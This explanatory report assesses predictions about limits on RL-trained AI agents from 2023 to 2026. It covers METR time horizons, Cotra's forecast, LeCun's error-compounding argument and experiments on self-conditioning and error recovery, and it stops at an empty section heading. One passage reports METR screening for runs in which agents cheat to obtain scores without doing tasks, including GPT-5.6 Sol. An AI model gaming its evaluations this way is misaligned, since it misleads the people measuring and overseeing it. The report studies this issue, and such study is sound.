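# Predicted limits on trained AI agents, 2023–2026, and how the predictions fared

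## What was predicted and how a prediction is scored

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. An agent is such a model running in a loop. It takes an action, such as calling a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it stops or runs out of budget. An agent that repairs software, for example, opens files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. In 2023 the best models could manage tasks that take a programmer a few minutes, and by late 2026 they were finishing some that take days.

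Between 2023 and 2026, researchers and commentators gave reasons why progress in trained AI agents would stop. Some only expressed doubt, but many named a mechanism whose consequences other people can check. Most of the arguments concerned end-to-end training, in which developers train the model itself on whole attempts at a task. The model then has to learn planning, tool use and recovery from mistakes, whereas in an older approach programmers built those abilities around the model.

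### One cycle of training

The cycle starts with a task and a way to check the result. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a codebase, and the check is a set of tests that the model cannot see. The model receives the bug report and some tools, then makes a full attempt of perhaps sixty actions. Each action is text the model writes, and the tool's output follows it. When the attempt ends, the tests run and produce a single number, 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. This number is called an outcome reward, and it doesn't show which actions helped.

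Then comes the update. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the general name for training in which a model attempts tasks and the training program makes rewarded attempts more likely. In one common form the model attempts the same task several times and the program compares the results. Suppose that two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt lies 0.75 above the average and each failed one 0.25 below it. Call that difference the advantage, A. The program then shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction

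Σ (over attempts i) Aᵢ · Σ (over actions t) ∇ log π(aₜ | everything before t)

where π is the probability that the model gave to the action it took, and ∇ marks the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. Every action in a successful attempt becomes a little more probable, and every action in a failed attempt a little less. A blunder inside a successful attempt gets the same upward push as the clever step that rescued it, and only over a great many attempts do such accidents average out. If all eight attempts fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

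Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by the autumn of 2025, developers of all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, with striking gains where answers are easy to verify.

A developer who wants the bug fixed can also leave the weights unchanged and improve the harness, or scaffold, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and control flow. She might add a tool that searches the code, a rule that makes the model run the tests before it stops, or a file of notes for work too long for the model to read at once. Or she might leave the harness unchanged too and use more inference compute, the computation a model uses while doing a task, so that it reasons for longer or makes more attempts. Any of these changes can turn a failure into a success.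 A model that fails in a bare loop may do well when the harness gives it one sub-goal at a time, but in that case training has not taught it to plan.

### The predicted limits

Perhaps the simplest argument is that errors accumulate. If each step carries some chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of completing the task falls with every added step. A related complaint is that agents are unreliable. An agent that succeeds at a task on half its tries may be useless to someone who needs it to succeed every time. Some critics held that language models cannot plan, and produce text that looks like a plan without working out whether its steps would succeed. Others granted that reinforcement learning raises scores, but thought it only brings out what the base model (the model trained to predict text, before reinforcement learning) could already do on a lucky attempt.

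Another argument is that training costs more per reward as tasks get longer, because a long task yields only one reward for hours of computation. Other sceptics expected practice on known tasks to help little in unfamiliar environments, such as a new game with unstated rules. Much valuable work also has no answer that a program can check, so there is nothing obvious to reward.

### Scoring a claim

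A prediction of this kind can be scored only if it has a mechanism, a measurable quantity, and a date. "Language models will never really plan" has no measurable quantity or date, so its defenders can always say that the latest success was not real planning. "No model will pass 50% on this benchmark by the end of 2026" has both but lacks a mechanism, so even if it comes true, we learn little about the next benchmark. A useful ceiling claim has all three parts and states that a method will stop improving at, or cannot pass, a given level on a given kind of task.

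Such a claim can meet four fates:

- It failed if systems passed the stated level within the stated time, under the conditions that the claimant set.
- It held in part if the mechanism proved real but weaker than predicted, or if systems passed the level only with help that the claim had ruled out.
- It still stands if people have run the relevant test on recent systems and those systems still fall short.
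- It is not yet testable if no available measurement could settle it, because the date lies ahead, the tasks do not exist or the data are private.

Treating a "not yet testable" prediction as one that "still stands" unfairly favours sceptics, because a test that nobody has run is no evidence of a limit. Accepting claims of progress that rest on private data likewise favours the other side. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, reported on 5 November 2026 that AI development at the company Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

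When an agent passes a predicted limit, the cause may be its training, its harness or its computation budget. The clearest test changes one of these and holds the others fixed. If the new model succeeds in the old harness with the old budget, training explains the improvement. Running the old model in the new harness, or with ten times the computation, tests the other two explanations. Published results seldom allow these comparisons, because developers often release a new model together with a new harness and a larger budget. The causes are also hard to separate in principle, because reinforcement learning is part of what enables a model to benefit from long reasoning. Bengio and his co-authors observed that the gains of 2025 had come largely without larger training runs. That is evidence against scale alone as the explanation, but it leaves open how much came from the new training and how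 much from the extra reasoning that the training made worthwhile.

The predictions that get repeated are also a biased sample, because people quote a claim that "AI cannot do X" when an AI does X but have little reason to repeat a claim that holds up. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, wrote that many prominent claims about what AI could not do had quickly proved false, and that it had become hard to state any stable limit. This describes the prominent claims fairly, but some of them became prominent partly because they were wrong.

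Optimistic predictions also miss, but these misses get less publicity. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. On METR's tests, that could have meant agents completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, reached that success rate on tasks of a little over two hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, reviewed her predictions for 2025 in Planned Obsolescence and found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, on which the leading score rose from about 2% to about 24% a week after she registered her prediction.

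Requiring a measurable quantity introduces a bias. When Cotra scored another batch of forecasts for Planned Obsolescence (2026) in August 2026, she conceded that she had picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that easily specified tasks are disproportionately easy for AI systems. Ceiling claims are biased in the same way, because the ones precise enough to fail are mostly about work that a program can grade, which is what reinforcement learning is best at. A high failure rate among precise claims is therefore weaker evidence about the vague ones than it seems.

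### METR's time horizon

The most quoted measure for long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

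Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?), while one of the eight-hour tasks asks for custom graphics-chip code that makes a financial testing tool thirty times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, 2,529 hours of work in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, except for 21 tasks where the researchers had only estimates. Each model, inside a harness, then attempted each task about eight times, and the team fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

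p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero. Each agent has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the models of 2025, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

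An agent's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%, because a task's length is only a rough measure of its difficulty. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the horizon went from two seconds to 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated 14 models afresh. On the new tasks the doubling time since 2023 came down from 165 days to 131. The main values since GPT-4 come from METR's estimates, some of them in the rounded form that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,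 gives:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | added to METR's chart in May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The direction of the trend is beyond dispute, but the individual estimates are uncertain. When METR changed its tasks in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps the curve's parameters from taking extreme values, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

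The human task times behind METR's horizons are also uncertain. METR treats the time for each task as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts and leaves out the people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried that uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time is much safer to cite than any single horizon, because it changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

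Even if the slope is sound, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. The fitted curve is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly harder for these systems than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls within that flat range.

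METR's staff try each new model on a small development set, pick a harness that suits it, make adjustments to remove spurious failures, and check that the model had enough tokens (units of text) to work with. This is sensible for measuring what a model can do at its best, but it means the series tracks models together with their harnesses and budgets. One therefore cannot conclude from a rise in the horizon alone that training removed a limit.

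The reviewers also look for cheating, meaning runs in which an agent obtains the score without doing the task. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers settle the final score. This is usually routine, but if a model cheats often, its horizon depends partly on how those runs are scored. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring the runs in which the model had cheated.

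There is a larger dispute about how far the hours carry over to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human sample is small and biased. METR's own researchers list differences from real work that support much of the first objection. A program scores every task, no other agents take part, and mistakes rarely have consequences. The researchers also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, and that agent performance matched what one would expect from the contractors' times. METR's hours therefore measure how long a task takes a capable person who is new to the project.

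That helps explain some puzzling figures from inside the companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeeded in October on an estimated 46% of real research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and on 35% of those that take four to eight. These rates imply a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, half a year after a model had reached sixteen hours on METR's tasks. Familiarity with the work could account for a gap of that size. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the true gap is much bigger. At 80% success, he finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's series are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The exact factors deserve little weight because he compares an extrapolation with an adjusted estimate, but no plausible adjustment makes an hour of METR's tasks equal to an hour of work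 inside the companies.

### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published a forecast of the longest 50% horizon that METR would have reported by the end of 31 December 2026, with nearly everything needed to score it. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, but "probably around 40 hours" in reality. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extrapolating the doubling rate from 2019 to 2025 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little because recent progress might be faster. She also warned that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

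By early March, Cotra had abandoned the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after its predecessor, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra explained in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she relied on results from the longest tasks, not on that estimate. METR's set contained 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours; the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months still to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was a horizon above 100 hours.

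The same 14 tasks are the reason METR could not say how good the model was. To estimate the task length at which success drops to one half, the fit needs both tasks the agent solves and tasks it fails. When an agent solves most of the hardest tasks, there are too few failures to put a firm upper limit on the estimate. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, in a remark Lee quotes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

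Suppose someone had turned Cotra's median into a ceiling and predicted that the horizon would not pass 24 hours in 2026. From May onwards, nobody could have scored that prediction, because a reading of "at least 16 hours" fits a true value of 17 hours or 170. The points on METR's chart would also have bunched up near the top of its range however fast the models were improving, and a sceptic could have taken this for the predicted stall. Checking how many of the hardest tasks remain unsolved, as Cotra did, helps distinguish a model that has stopped improving from a test that has run out of hard tasks.

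Cotra suspected that harder tasks would not fully solve the problem, because the concept of a time horizon may itself stop being meaningful for very long tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, since each step depends on the one before. A month of software work divides fairly well into pieces that several people can do at once, and a year of it nearly always should. METR already does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. If most very long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that can handle two weeks of work might, with good record-keeping and other agents to share the work, make progress on projects of any size. Its horizon, measured in the hours one person would need, would then rise sharply without a matching increase in skill. Cotra thought this would probably not work completely, guessing that dividing a six-month project into pieces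 clean enough for workers who lack the wider picture might itself be a two-month task.

METR did build longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some capabilities, while models stayed weaker at work that requires judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats the headline figure from The Information, which is that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

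If a working week means 40 hours, the imagined 24-hour ceiling went from "not yet testable" to "failed" in November, six months after the old tasks could no longer test it. Cotra's original forecast did better than she had come to expect. Forty hours was her 80th percentile, which is reasonably close for a forecast, and it is well below her revised median of 100 hours. The revised median may still prove accurate, since 12 hours in early February, doubling every 3.6 months, gives about 45 hours by Astra's release in September and close to 100 by the end of December. But that calculation starts from an estimate with a twelvefold interval and ends on a different set of tasks, and the 40-hour figure comes second-hand from the press. The evidence is enough to reject a 24-hour ceiling, but not to choose between 40 and 100 hours.

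## Errors that accumulate over many steps

The best-known argument that errors accumulate comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta when he presented it in March 2023, at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory grounding, and he was still giving it in lectures two and a half years later. The argument is about autoregressive models, which include nearly all large language models. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, computing each from all the text so far, and cannot delete a token once it has written it.

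LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington, drew all possible token sequences as a tree, with a tree of correct answers inside it. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the inner tree. If an answer has n tokens and there is no way back, then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time and an answer of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

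In a thread about the debate, reproduced in Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot remove the problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer, might also reduce e, but he said the exponential would remain. He argued that a real solution would have to make language models non-autoregressive while keeping them fluent.

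LeCun's proposed redesign would plan before acting. A "world model" predicts the result of an imagined sequence of actions, a cost function measures how far that result is from the goal, and the system searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. This lets the system detect a bad step before taking it. LeCun's slides also recommended abandoning reinforcement learning, except to adjust the world model or the cost estimates when a plan did not produce the predicted outcome. Developers of language models did the opposite, so the later results are a fair test of both his advice and his formula.

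### What the formula assumes

Multiplying (1 − e) by itself n times assumes that each token has the same chance of error whatever came before it. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption. Fridman asked whether a model's training data might instead lead it to correct itself or gravitate towards the truth.

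That question also affects the other assumption, that no error can be repaired. Whether this holds depends on what counts as a correct answer. The model cannot erase a token, so a single wrong one is fatal if every token has to be right. But if only the outcome counts, a text that contains a mistake and then its correction is still inside the tree. When the bug-fixing agent writes a faulty line, sees a test fail and replaces the line, the error stays in its transcript, but the repaired program passes.

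Suppose an agent takes sixty actions and writes 500 tokens for each, or 30,000 tokens total. If it made an average of one fatal error per thousand tokens, its chance of success would be less than one in a trillion. To succeed half the time, it could average no more than one fatal error per 43,000 tokens or so. Agents now finish tasks of this size, so either fatal errors have become extremely rare or most errors are not fatal.

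### From step accuracy to task length

Let p = 1 − e be the chance of getting one step right, where a step may be a token, a line of arithmetic or an agent's action. The chance of getting H steps right in a row is pᴴ. To find the length at which success has dropped to some level s, set pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms gives H ln p = ln s, so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% step accuracy, the 50% horizon is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or 69 steps. At 99.9% it is 693.

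| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When the error rate e is small, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/e, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the horizon ten times longer.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) adopts LeCun's assumptions for the sake of argument and draws an optimistic conclusion from the same algebra. A model must raise its step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5% to extend its horizon from 64 steps to 128, but only from 99.86% to 99.93% to extend it from 512 to 1,024. Each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller gain in step accuracy than the last, so a steady exponential trend like METR's is compatible with ever smaller gains on short questions.

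Now drop the assumption that errors are final. Suppose an agent still goes wrong on one step in a hundred but at once notices and repairs nine errors in every ten. The rate of lasting errors is then

0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001

and the 50% horizon is 693 steps. An agent with 99.9% step accuracy and no ability to repair anything has exactly the same horizon. A developer can therefore lengthen an agent's tasks either by preventing errors or by teaching the agent to fix them, and success rates alone won't reveal which of the two happened.

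Recovery can also change the shape of the curve. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposed an alternative with two states, on track and off track. At each step an agent on track has probability e of going astray, and an agent that has gone astray has probability r of getting back. After n steps, the chance of being on track is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)ⁿ

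As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays constant. With e at 1% and r at 10%, the chance that the agent's work is sound levels off at about 91%, however long the task. Such an agent makes more errors in total as the task goes on, but its work is sound at most steps.

Real tasks involve both reversible and irreversible errors. An agent can rewrite a wrong line of code, but it cannot unsend an email or restore a file that nobody backed up. If even a small fraction of errors is irreversible, the probability of success still eventually falls exponentially with the number of steps. LeCun's formula then applies again, with e now meaning the probability per step of a mistake that the agent never undoes. Toby Ord's half-life model of METR's results uses the same curve, but with the time a task takes a human in place of the number of steps.

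Miranda suggested settling the matter by fitting both curves to success rates at different lengths, for models that work with a strict checker such as the one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proposal included no data, but comparing autoregressive models with and without a checker is more useful than comparing them with some other design.

### Imitation and its blind spot

Some of LeCun's defenders thought the problem was worse than a series of independent errors. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a careful version of this argument by a commenter called Razied. A model trained to predict human text is trained only on text that humans wrote. When it writes at length, it has to continue its own output, which differs slightly from human text, and each difference makes further ones more likely.

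In Razied's chess example, the model at some point writes that a queen was captured when it was not. Chess books do not contain that mistake, so the training data has no examples of how to continue after it. The model continues as if the capture had happened, and soon its moves make no sense. In a later trial reported in the comments, GPT-4 played legal and decent chess for about thirty moves, then lost track of the pieces and suggested three moves, all illegal.

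Razied agreed with LeCun's conclusion but blamed learning by pure imitation instead. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs to copy an expert know this problem well. The expert rarely gets into trouble, so a system trained to copy the expert never sees how to get out of it. Razied thought that fixing this in a language model would require people to write corrections to its mistakes on a scale many times larger than the internet, and that such a dataset was unlikely ever to exist.

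The estimate assumes that people must write the corrections. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own mistakes, and every rewarded attempt in which it recovers from one teaches it to recover. Sinha and colleagues trace the idea to 2015, when Ranzato and co-authors proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for "exposure bias", a similar mismatch between training on existing text and generating from the model's own output. If pure imitation causes the errors to accumulate, developers can change the training and keep the autoregressive design.

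Another commenter thought LeCun's claim already refuted. A model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, look at it again and replace it with the right one. Its chance of being wrong then goes up and comes down again, so errors do not simply pile up with length. A defender of LeCun replied with an argument that makes no mention of right answers. Call the distribution of human text P and that of the model's text Q. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about exp(−n·H(P)), where H is the entropy, or average surprise per token. Under P, a typical text from the model has a probability of about

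exp(−n · (D(Q‖P) + H(Q)))

where D measures how far the model's distribution departs from the human one. If the sum in the inner brackets is larger than H(P), the model's text becomes exponentially less probable than human text as it gets longer. It is then on unfamiliar ground, where nothing guarantees good continuations.

The author replied that the model doesn't need to produce text that a human would probably have written, only continuations that each make sense. That seems right, and the condition on the sum isn't met automatically either. A model that predicted human text accurately and always chose the most likely next word would write something more probable than typical human prose, and duller. The exchange still left a good empirical question about whether a model gets worse once its context contains its own mistakes.

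### An experiment with addition

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that isolated execution, the ability to do the same easy thing correctly many times. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter English words. In every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The dictionary contained all the knowledge the task required, and the sequence of words served as the plan.

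Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted more turns than smaller ones, even when both could do a single step almost perfectly, so the extra size improved something other than knowledge.

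The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the run went on, whereas constant, independent errors would have left it flat. The researchers considered two explanations: models might cope badly with long texts of any kind, or a model might do worse because it could see its own earlier errors. To tell these apart, they replaced the model's past answers with their own, in the same format, and chose what share would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, scoring whether the model updated the total correctly on that turn, even if the total was already wrong.

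Both explanations were partly true. With a perfect history, the smaller models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text matters. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a history full of errors contains more errors.

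Increasing model size helped with only one of the two problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, among them DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when their history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to it. LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, treats errors as independent. In these models one error made the next more likely, so a long task could go wrong faster than the formula predicts from the error rate in the first few steps.

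Thinking models, which developers have trained through reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer, behaved differently. When thinking was switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same whatever the share of errors in their history, even when every previous answer was wrong.

It is less clear which change was responsible. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing a text towards getting a task right. But the thinking setup also leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, which may reduce the influence of those turns. When the researchers removed earlier turns from the history of ordinary models, a harness change that involves no training, self-conditioning also became milder. Asking ordinary models to check their own answers or reason step by step did not fully solve the problem. Training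 therefore removed self-conditioning in combination with leaving out earlier reasoning, and a simple harness change could reduce it without training.

The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn by finding the longest list of words that it summed correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. For four other 2025 models, the table gives the measured length and the error rate per step that it would imply if the rate were constant and errors were never corrected.

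| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The comparison between answering directly and reasoning first is the most damaging result for LeCun's argument. In his formula, n is the number of tokens, and each additional token is another chance to go wrong. Models that reasoned first wrote far more tokens than models that answered directly, and they were right far more often. The extra tokens held intermediate results that made the next step easy. Taking a majority vote over several short attempts brought only marginal gains, so the benefit came from reasoning at greater length within one attempt. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, though models trained with reinforcement learning gained more from it than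 models only prompted to reason.

Adding numbers is not a practical use for an agent, since a one-line program can do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks. The single-turn version is less representative because a sum can in principle be computed in parallel, while most long tasks cannot. The addition task also doesn't test whether a model can correct its mistakes, because its measure of length ends a run at the first wrong total. Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests too, including an online shopping task. They suspect that Apple's researchers mistook execution errors in their puzzle study for an inability to reason.

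### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In October 2023 Huang and colleagues claimed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that language models cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. If true, this would rescue much of LeCun's argument. The "Yet" in the title, which later quotations tend to drop, limits the claim to the models of the time. The condition about feedback is just as important, because a model that rereads its own argument has to find the mistake with the same abilities that produced it, whereas an agent that runs a program and sees an error message gets new information.

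The addition experiment is only indirect evidence on this. Prompting ordinary models to check their own answers helped too little, which fits Huang and colleagues' claim. The thinking models did well without any feedback, but the researchers read their reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. The models were ignoring old mistakes, which is useful but different from finding and fixing them.

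*OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on repair. The researchers built open-source software for training a model inside the harnesses that people actually use. They started with a thinking model of 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, and trained it on everyday office tasks such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket. In the first stage, the model imitated 892 successful runs by a stronger model. In the second, it practised on 343 tasks by reinforcement learning. The researchers then compared 100 runs of the model from after each stage.

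In the first stage, the smaller model imitated only successful runs by the stronger model, so it saw few examples of recovering from errors. Yu and colleagues measured error recovery as the share of runs that solved the task after at least one command had failed. Reinforcement learning raised both this share and self-verification, the share of changes that the model checked by reading back the result, for example by listing the tasks after creating one. On the ClawEval benchmark, inside the Codex harness, the success rate for single attempts rose from 21.1% to 32.5%. The harness was the same before and after, so the gain came from training.

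Most of the gain was in consistency. In the benchmark's standard harness, the model solved 55.9% of tasks at least once in three attempts, up from 52.1%, and solved 31.7% all three times, up from 21.7%. Fewer lasting errors would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that better recovery from errors was the cause.

Even after reinforcement learning, recovery was the weakest of the five abilities the researchers measured. They suspect that it is hard to acquire from reinforcement learning alone and may need its own data or training methods. The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because recovery counts only if the agent goes on to solve the whole task, and this agent solved about a third of its tasks in that harness. A run could repair its failed command and still score zero for an unrelated reason, whereas self-verification only requires the agent to check its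 work. The five percentages also have different denominators and difficulties, so recovery could come last without being the skill the model had learned least well. The test used a small open model, so it provides little evidence about the largest ones.

The claim by Huang and colleagues deserves the mark "held in part". It excluded outside feedback, and the agents in this experiment recovered by using such feedback, in the form of failed commands. That restriction often matters little to someone who uses an agent, because work with code, files and websites provides outside feedback. It matters more for an essay or a legal argument, where mistakes don't produce error messages.

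### What LeCun says now

LeCun has not withdrawn the argument, but his emphasis has shifted. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he again declared autoregressive language models "doomed" at a New York University seminar on 10 September 2025. In a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, covered by The Decoder, he accepted that predicting one token after another works for language, where the vocabulary is finite. He argued that it fails for the physical world, which is continuous and noisy, because no model can list everything that might happen next in a video and assign each possibility a probability.

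In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun named three limitations of language models. He said that they try to predict details that nobody can predict, that they lack a world model to plan with, and that training them on experts' answers can never cover the endless supply of unusual questions, so a system that seemed brilliant suddenly looks stupid. He did not list the multiplication of token errors. He also said that "there's no search in a pure LLM", and that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are no longer pure language models.

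This distinction has some merit. A system that tries several plans and discards the bad ones does part of what LeCun called for in 2023, and a coding agent that runs tests relies on a check outside the model. If his claim concerned only a model that writes from beginning to end without reasoning, using tools or checking its work, much of the evidence since supports him. For example, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add seven numbers under those conditions.

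But the distinction does not cover the thinking models. DeepSeek-R1 is still autoregressive. Like its predecessor, it writes a single chain of tokens from left to right, and no second network chooses among candidates while it works. It differs mainly in that it writes more before answering and was trained with a method that LeCun, in his slides, had advised researchers to abandon.

### Scoring the three parts

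If errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to correct, an agent's chance of success over n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the chance of an error at each step. This report does not grade the formula as a prediction because it follows mathematically from those assumptions, and no experiment could refute it.

Errors were not independent in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested without thinking enabled, but this does not support the optimists, because the dependence made those models perform worse. The assumption that agents cannot recover from errors was partly right. Agents do repair mistakes, and reinforcement learning makes them better at it, but recovery was still poor in the one agent for which this report has measurements, and some mistakes cannot be repaired. The rate at which the best agents of 2026 make irreparable mistakes would matter most for very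 long tasks, but developers publish overall success rates, which do not isolate it.

LeCun wrote that training could not eliminate errors entirely, and that still stands, though it is equally true of people, who finish long projects anyway. His claim that the problem was not fixable without a major redesign failed, at least for text and code. He gave no date or length, which would normally make the claim hard to score, but one sufficient fix is enough to refute it. Autoregressive models now complete software tasks that take a skilled person days, with the help of reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools that report errors.

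## Reliability as tasks get longer

An agent that completes a two-day task on one attempt may fail it on the next. METR's headline time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and few people would delegate work such as bookkeeping at that success rate. METR also publishes the shorter horizon at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. Nobody has enough data to measure a 99% horizon directly, so any estimate of it depends on an assumption about how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

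### The half-life model

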